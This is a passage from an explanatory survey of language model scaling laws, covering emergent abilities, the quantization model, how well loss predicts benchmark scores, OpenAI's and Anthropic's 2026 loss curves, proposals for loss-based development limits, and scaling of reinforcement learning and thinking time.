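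The effect comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same chance of getting each token right, given that the earlier ones were right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per answer token (nats) | Average number of tokens right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
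| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct tokens, the largest gain in the table, but raises the whole-answer score only from almost nothing to 11%. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 adds half as many correct tokens and raises the whole-answer score by 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.5 chance per token would usually get none right, the same score as a model that had learned nothing.

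The last column is a smooth function of the loss, since the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−10 × loss per token). It looks like a jump because evaluators usually plot only a few models of very different sizes. If the loss on the answer tokens starts at 0.69 and halves with each tenfold increase in size, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. An evaluator who tested only the first two sizes would have little reason to expect the other three scores.

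Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on addition problems and found that larger models predicted progressively more digits correctly, so the ability to add grew gradually (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The arithmetic also applies to tasks with several steps. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) treats the success rate on a task of p steps as the success rate on one step raised to the power p. A model that answers 80% of exam questions correctly would then get five in a row right 33% of the time.

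Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. For six emergent tasks from BIG-bench, they measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers and found that it fell with scale even among small models whose scores were near random. Both papers therefore agree that a model can improve while its score stays near zero, but they differ on how much of the emergence this explains.

### What the critique leaves unexplained

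Many of the tasks on which Wei and colleagues saw jumps are multiple-choice, so the model doesn't produce a long string of tokens whose probabilities multiply. The critique could still apply to these tasks, because multiple-choice scoring has a threshold. The model gets no credit until the correct option is the most probable one, so that option's probability can rise from 0.10 to 0.24 without changing the score.

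Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. They scored checkpoints from several points in training by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The last two measures vary continuously, without a threshold, yet all three improved abruptly once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it, instead of defining emergence by model size.

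Chance in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models on addition many times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and other random parts of a run. They tested whether the skill carried over to sums of other lengths, and scored each model by its highest loss on any single token of the answer, a continuous measure. The scores fell into two separate clusters, one much better than the other. In the table above, every token improves gradually and independently of the others. If a model instead suddenly learns a rule such as carrying, many digits become correct together, and even a continuous score shows a jump.

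Wei and colleagues also could not tell from a task's loss curve, even when it fell smoothly, at what scale the score would start to rise sharply. A forecaster could calculate that scale with the table's arithmetic, but would first have to predict the loss on the answers themselves, which differs from the average loss over a web corpus.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that jumps on an all-or-nothing test but grows steadily on a finer one should still count as emergent. The answer depends on what the score is for. Someone forecasting the next model should use the finer score because it gives earlier warning. Someone who needs correct sums has little use for an answer with nine of ten digits right, so for that person the model does become useful abruptly. All-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the jumps reported in 2022, including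 the best-known arithmetic ones, but the results on exam questions and on random seeds show that some jumps remain under continuous scoring.

### How many small jumps could add up to a smooth curve

Performance on particular tasks can improve suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth, as Kaplan and colleagues had warned. In 2023 Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark proposed an explanation, the quantization model of neural scaling. ("Quantization" here means that knowledge comes in discrete units, not that parameters are stored in fewer bits.) The explanation assumes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, that a model either has or lacks each skill, and that models learn the skills in order of how often each is needed.

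Suppose that exactly one skill matters for each token, and that the kth most common skill matters for 1/(k(k + 1)) of tokens. The shares are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. A model that has the n most common skills lacks the one it needs for 1/(n + 1) of tokens. If lacking the needed skill adds 2 nats to the loss on a token, the average loss above the floor is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.2 with 9 skills, 0.02 with 99 and 0.002 with 999. The loss follows a smooth power law, although the model acquires each skill all at once. When it acquires the thousandth skill, its average loss falls by about two millionths of a nat, while its score on a task that needs that skill goes from chance to near perfect.

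If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + a), the loss above the floor falls as 1/n^a, where n is the number of skills the model has learned. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, a is also the exponent for parameters in a scaling law. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 would then mean that frequencies fall as 1/k^1.34. Halving the loss above the floor would take nearly eight times as many skills, each rarer than the last.

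The model also gives an exponent for training data if we assume that a network must see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it. The number of skills it learns then grows as D^(1/(1 + a)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−a/(1 + a)). For a = 0.34 this gives 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published but much further from the corrected value of 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained. With this assumption, the data exponent must always be smaller than the parameter exponent, but in the corrected fit it is slightly larger. This mismatch is evidence against the added assumption, but it doesn't affect the basic idea of discrete skills.

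Other theories obtain the power law without any ranking of skills. Yizhou Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes it to three features of how the models work:

- **Width.** A model stores many more features of text than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so they interfere with each other. This adds a loss proportional to 1/width.
- **Depth.** The layers mostly do similar work and reduce error by averaging, which adds a loss proportional to 1/depth.
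- **Training time.** The function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities slows learning when only a few tokens are plausible. This adds a loss that shrinks as the cube root of training time.

When width and depth grow together, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so the losses from width and depth together fall as N^(−1/3), which is close to the measured exponents. Liu fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 of the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, compared with predictions of 1, 1 and 1/3.

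The two accounts disagree about where the exponent comes from. If it reflects how often skills occur, it should change with the text. Liu argues that it depends on the architecture and on general properties of language, so it should hardly change between corpora. Kaplan's exponent for parameters held across several kinds of text, which fits Liu's view. But those corpora could have similar distributions of skills, so the evidence doesn't rule out the other account. Liu accepts that the ranking of features explains power laws in simpler linear models.

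The quantization model makes a useful prediction about tasks even if its exponents are wrong. Different corpora require skills at different frequencies, so a model trained on legal documents and one trained on computer code could reach the same loss with largely different skills, and therefore do well on different tasks.

### How often a task score follows the loss

In the simplest case, a task score is a straight-line function of the loss, or of a simple transformation of it such as perplexity. Gadre and colleagues reported such relations in 2024, which let a developer predict a large model's score from small ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted the 46 tasks in that study by the shape of their curves. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, the score fell as the loss decreased, rose and then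 fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose abruptly.

They also compared ten tasks that both Gadre's team and another group had used. Three showed visibly different trends in the two studies, even though both teams trained on some of the same text and used the same benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one set of models improved and then got worse, while the other improved cleanly. The two groups' versions of the test differed in the number of answer choices, among other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in the second group's results because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. So some of the irregular 61% probably reflects the design of the experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho make a similar point about their findings, which describe current practice and draw on only two earlier studies.

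Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, got better forecasts of task scores with a more flexible predictor, a neural network with 19.5 million parameters. They trained it on data from 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 mixes of training text. It predicts the scores over the last 80% of a new run from the scores over the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text.

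On 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits a logistic curve to each task, was off by 3.56 points on average, even though the team gave it the true future loss. A logistic curve starts near chance, rises and levels off. The test runs included new random seeds, a corpus the network had not been trained on, and models of up to 12 billion parameters from other families. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on those other families as on new seeds.

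Hu and colleagues also tested two cut-down versions of their network to find out which information helped. One received only the early task scores, and the other received those scores and the average probability over the text instead of the individual probabilities. The table gives the error in percentage points for four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Logistic curve | Network, early scores only | Network, scores and average | Network, scores and individual tokens |
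|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, adding the average loss made predictions worse than using no loss information, while adding the individual token losses made them better. This supports the team's view that averaging throws away useful information, since two models can have the same average while one does well on common tokens and badly on rare ones. But the 66 tasks appear to be nine benchmarks plus the 57 subjects of MMLU, and on MMLU the individual token losses added only about 0.1 points of accuracy. Most of the gain over the logistic curves there came from seeing the early scores. The network also predicts the rest of a run that has already started, which is easier than predicting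 a large model's performance from small models before anyone trains it.

### Equal loss on the same text

The curve relating loss to accuracy on a task can be irregular and still be the same for every model. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, shows this with small models all trained on one corpus, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for educational value. In one set of runs, the team randomly varied the number of layers and the width, along with settings such as the learning rate, then plotted accuracy against loss on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and BoolQ.

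On each task, models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size and settings, so plotting score against loss gave a single, somewhat noisy curve. The shape of the curve differed widely between tasks, and scores did not always rise as loss fell. The team used this relationship as a check when comparing two transformer designs, which place a rescaling step at different points in each layer. Both designs followed a common trend, so the team could compare them by which one reached a given loss with less compute.

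Lourie and colleagues relied for this principle on a larger study from the previous year. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks instead of the accuracy, and fitted

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where L_text is the loss on ordinary text, the two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach, and K and κ are constants from the fit. This is a power law between two losses, each measured from its own floor. It held even on the harder set of ARC questions, where one family of models never scored above chance. As in the scoring critique, the loss on the answers improves before the accuracy does.

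The team then retrained the models from scratch, changing one feature at a time, to see whether they moved to a different curve. The number of layers, the width, the amount of text the model could read at once (between 1,024 and 3,076 tokens) and the optimiser settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer had a small effect. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, which reads text in sequence and has no attention mechanism, moved the curve only slightly.

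Liu suspects that a wide network and a deep one with the same loss might still differ, with the wide one better at tasks that need knowledge and the deep one better at reasoning. Experiments so far have not shown such a difference, but the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had only around 400 million parameters, and most of the benchmarks test knowledge and common sense. The idea remains untested on large models and long reasoning problems.

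*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern across different ways of expanding a limited training set. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss, runs at every scale fell on one curve. Models of this size score close to random on school mathematics, trivia and coding problems, so for these the researchers used the loss on the correct answers instead, and again found a single curve. Averaging over several tasks smooths out the irregularities in each, so this result is compatible with the irregular curves that Lourie, Hu and Cho found on individual tasks.

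### Equal loss on different text

Loss predicts ability less well when the training text changes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models of about 420 million parameters after training each on roughly 8 billion tokens from one of three corpora. In the table below, "general text" is the average loss on five corpora, and "task answers" is the average loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks. Lower is better in every column.

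| Training text | Model | General text | Task answers | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4, filtered web pages | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4, filtered web pages | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
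| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, yet their losses on MMLU answers are 2.24 and 5.33. The models trained on the Pile predict general text best but do much worse on MMLU than the FineWeb-Edu models. C4 gives a slightly lower loss than the others on HellaSwag, so no corpus is best on every task. By contrast, switching from Llama to Mamba on the same corpus changes the MMLU loss by at most 0.3.

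The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on a collection of computer code, the C4 models seemed to achieve better scores at worse losses. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the measuring text reversed the order of the two groups. A developer choosing between corpora could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

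Giving some tokens more weight than others might restore the link between loss and task performance. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, first confirmed that the link is unreliable. They trained two series of models on different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. At the same training compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Public models with the same average loss also had different scores on MMLU and BBH.

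The method gives each token in a validation text a weight for a particular ability. A language model with fixed parameters reads the text, and a small added layer assigns the weights. An S-shaped curve that starts at the score for random guessing then maps the weighted loss to a predicted task score. The procedure alternates between fitting the curve and adjusting the weights until the predictions match the models' known scores. For mathematics, the weights could emphasise tokens that depend on a calculation over those that only continue a common phrase.

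Ge and colleagues tested the weighting on more than 50 public models and six benchmarks, using the smaller models in a series to predict the scores of the larger ones. They report a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. They also used the weights to predict the scores of their own models trained on different data mixes. But the method needs known task scores to learn the weights, and its 550 validation examples came largely from the benchmarks. It estimates scores that one already knows how to measure, with less computation, and doesn't show that ordinary loss on ordinary text is enough to predict them.

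Public models differ in their training text and in most other respects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores for about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. More compute lowers the loss predictably when the corpus stays the same, but changing the corpus as well can cancel the improvement on a task that the extra compute would have produced.

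How well loss predicts task performance depends on whether the data mix stays the same. When it does, two models with equal loss should have similar abilities, and a new design that reaches the same loss with less compute is a real improvement in efficiency. Lower loss usually brings higher scores, though not on every task, and developers have to measure how scores on a task change with loss before using loss to forecast them. When the mix changes, loss measures how well a model predicts the evaluation text, and developers have to test the models directly on the tasks to find out which is better.

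## Loss at the frontier in 2026, and gains that loss does not show

Most published loss curves come from models far smaller than the ones people use, because the companies that train the largest models long kept their curves secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward, and on 4 December Anthropic released its own curve. The two releases show that loss still partly tracks ability in the strongest models, but ability also rose greatly during nearly three years in which OpenAI's loss hardly changed.

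### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the cross-entropy loss (log-perplexity) of OpenAI's base models on held-out code from the company's codebase. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given the text they were trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability.

| Base model | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki links to this loss |
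|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain of thought |
| The model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that he cannot yet name |

The third column is e raised to the power of minus the loss, which equals the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. A rise from 40% to 47% can reflect a much larger relative improvement on the harder tokens, because code contains many tokens, such as closing brackets, that any good model predicts almost with certainty. Suppose that four-fifths of the tokens are like that and the whole loss comes from the remaining fifth. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability on those harder tokens doubles,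 from 1.1% to 2.2%. Differences per token also multiply over a long text, so a loss lower by 0.15 makes a passage of 100 tokens about three million times more probable.

Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. His forecast for losses from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore hard to test, because almost any striking new skill would confirm it.

When models reach that range depends on which part of the curve one extrapolates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The internal model had reached 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),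 a Chinese news report. From there, the loss would fall to 0.70 in under three months at the faster rate and in about a year and a half at the slower one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

OpenAI's graph plots loss against the date, so it is not a scaling law. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is at most about 170 times what Chinchilla used in 2022. Better training recipes may therefore account for much of the fall in loss.

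### The case for loss as the main measure

Pachocki thinks post-training mostly draws out abilities already latent in the base model. If so, he argues, new abilities that are hard to foresee come mainly from better prediction, so a developer who wants early warning of them should watch the loss.

Loss also stays useful for longer than other tests. The benchmarks of the GPT-3 period were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and the earlier models would score too low on today's benchmarks for a useful comparison. Loss can place both generations on one scale. It also stays meaningful when AI systems do more of the research, because it measures the result regardless of who did the work.

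Pachocki names four weaknesses of loss as a measure of progress. Developers use different evaluation texts and training mixes, which makes their losses hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to a task that anyone cares about. The lowest possible loss is unknown, and he expects that smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability as models get closer to it. Loss also does not reflect progress made outside pre-training, especially chain-of-thought reasoning.

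He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

### Doubts about the measurement

In response to the call for openness, Microsoft ran its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission, and got a loss of 0.819, close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison is fair because both companies use the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte, according to the newsletter thezvi. A loss of 0.819 nats per token is 1.18 bits per token, or about 0.30 bits per byte if a token of code averages four bytes. Two companies would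 still need to test on the same text to compare their losses, and OpenAI's codebase is private.

The tokenizer could also distort OpenAI's own curve. OpenAI used the same tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to one with a larger vocabulary from GPT-4o onward. A larger vocabulary generally splits a text into fewer tokens, so the same total loss gives a higher average per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch after GPT-4 may therefore hide some real improvement, unless OpenAI corrected for the change.

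Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluation set is small. Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code than older ones, so a loss measured on code could exaggerate general progress. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, tested this on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He found that the losses on web text, on code and on a mixture of other text correlated strongly, and that his main result hardly depended on which he used. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the share of code in the training data may vary more among OpenAI's models than among the open ones.

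Anthropic's curve is an independent check on the sudden acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper, published it in reply to Pachocki. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in a different unit, so one can compare only the shapes of the two curves. According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Loss fell about 1.7 times as fast in the second interval as in the first. This may overstate the speed-up, because the first two models are dated by their release and the last was still internal. On this evidence, progress in pre-training sped up at both companies, but so far only OpenAI's curve shows a sevenfold acceleration.

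### The flat years

The new figures also bear on an older dispute about the returns from larger training runs. In late 2024, news outlets reported that AI companies found these returns disappointing. Early the next year, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model, in February 2025 to a cool reception. GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times more than the one before.

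Industry analysts explained this as a pause. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites estimates by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, which would have continued the old trend, might have used about half of them for three months, while the company also needed them for experiments and for serving users. Reinforcement learning offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost.

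Pachocki's graph supports the explanation that progress in pre-training paused. Loss changed little between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but the larger GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in the middle of that period, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026. A limit on pre-training would have prevented both improvements. The graph cannot show how much of the later fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

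Models' abilities kept improving during the years when loss was flat. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The rate for models without such reasoning is 6 points a year. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki, compares losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. The table gives the figures for OpenAI's models, as reported by 机器之心.

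| Model | Loss of the base model | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. At 14 points a year, that is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. o3 scores about 147 on Epoch's public version of the index, so the gap does not depend on Anthropic's way of scoring. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

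GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z gives probability zero to any token containing it, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

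### Why written reasoning leaves the loss unchanged

When evaluators measure loss on a fixed text, the model has to predict each token in a single pass, without writing anything first. Suppose the text contains "17 × 24 = 408", 408 is one token, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.05. This adds 3.0 nats to the total loss. If a user asks the same question and lets the model first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it might then give 408 a probability of 0.98. But 408 comes right after the equals sign in the evaluation text, so its loss there is still 3.0 nats. Written steps also enlarge the set of problems a model can solve, for reasons that come from complexity theory.

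The published figures are also for base models, before any reinforcement learning. The almost equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that OpenAI built all three on the same base model or very similar ones. If so, post-training and longer reasoning account for nearly all the difference in their scores.

An evaluator could let a model write a chain of thought before predicting each token of the evaluation text. But the loss would then depend on how much the model wrote, so it would no longer measure the base model alone, and scoring a long text would take a great deal of computation.

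According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models can complete a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. This is to be expected, since loss measures how well a model predicts in a single pass.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in failed ones. This provides little information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the method reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

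A rough calculation shows where such a factor comes from. If a chain of thought has 10,000 tokens and the program returns only "right" or "wrong", the model gets at most one bit of feedback. Pre-training on 10,000 tokens at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 nats, or 1.3 bits, gives feedback on every token, up to about 13,000 bits. But a bit confirming that a whole proof works may help a model solve problems far more than a bit about which word came next in a web page.

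In 2025 Khatri and colleagues studied how scores grow with this kind of training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and fitted S-shaped curves to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling the rate approaches, M is the compute at which the model reaches half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, setting B = 1 gives the following curve.

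| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how much compute the model needed to approach it. Two methods can therefore perform equally well in a short run but very differently in a long one. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and used the fitted curve to predict its performance in a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

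The 2020 laws have a different shape, with no loss floor. Hoffmann's later formula has one, but halving the distance to it takes about 50 times the compute. In the table above, once the model is well past M, each doubling of compute roughly halves the distance to the ceiling, so most of the curve lies within two orders of magnitude of compute.

The loss floor depends only on the text, whereas the ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on the model, the problems and the method, so developers can raise it by changing any of these. A reinforcement learning curve is therefore useful for planning a particular run but is a poor basis for forecasting what reinforcement learning in general can achieve.

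The early gains were cheap partly because companies started from small budgets, where a tenfold increase costs little, but that advantage shrinks as spending grows. By late 2025, effective post-training was starting to cost about as much as pre-training, and researchers at Epoch AI expected its growth to slow within little more than a year, according to Transformer. This gave companies another reason to return to larger pre-training runs.

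The gains may also be uneven. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared, but one of its four metrics, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models in that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setting. Epoch also cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months, so its data cannot separate their effects.

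### Scaling curves for thinking time

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it plotted accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line, both with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time (the compute a model spends on an answer after training). The line cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It is compatible with the S-shaped curves of Khatri and colleagues, which are nearly straight in the middle when compute is on a logarithmic axis.

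A model can also spend extra compute on separate attempts at the same problem. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues (2024), found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. Across many problems of different difficulty, the unsolved share shrinks much more slowly, because the easy problems are solved first and the remaining ones need more attempts. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

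Like the 2020 laws, this is a power law, but it describes unsolved problems instead of loss. It also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Software tests and proof checkers can do that for code and formal mathematics, but a user with a hundred essays still has to read them to choose one.

A company pays once for pre-training and reinforcement learning, which improve every later answer, but it pays for thinking time on each question. A tenfold increase in thinking time may therefore be sensible for an open problem in mathematics and wasteful for a spelling correction. Reinforcement learning and thinking time also depend on each other, because much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from teaching the model to make good use of a longer chain of thought.

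### How much of the progress loss explains

OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics followed its move to a base model with a loss of about 0.76, which suggests that the lower loss caused them. The newsletter thezvi accepts that the results followed the move but asks whether the lower loss was the cause, since post-training and almost everything else improved over the same period.

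The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives some evidence that lower loss causes higher scores. Neither is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. But this is only one pair, and the two models differ in more than their loss. The controlled studies of small models give better evidence, because they show that lower loss on the same training text usually brings better task scores.

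The rates of change suggest that there is no simple conversion from loss to ability. After February 2026 OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster than before, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index. Ability may improve after a delay, while developers learn how to post-train a stronger base model, or the same reduction in loss may now raise the index by fewer points than it used to.

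Ivanov tried to separate the effect of loss from that of other changes in 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula that predicts each model's score from its base model's loss and its release date explains 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress is not explained by lower loss. The release date stands in for every other change over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning and better fine-tuning examples. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

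If it does carry over, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Kaplan expects that developers under a cap would work more on reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which could raise the 6.9 points. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found suggest the figure could fall instead, since gains from reinforcement learning on a base model of fixed quality could run out.

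A cap would also make loss a less reliable measure, because customers do not pay for low loss and developers can raise it at almost no commercial cost. For example, they can change how the learning rate decays at the end of training and still get equally good results after reinforcement learning. To make its finished model look weaker on a capabilities test, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

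## What a model can compute in a single pass

A base model's loss reflects what it can do in a single pass, which runs the input through its layers once and produces one token. Larger models usually do better in a single pass, but any given model has the same number of layers whether the input is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. To study which problems a fixed number of layers can decide, theorists translate the model into a circuit.

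### Circuits, size and depth

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which takes some bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, however much hardware is available.

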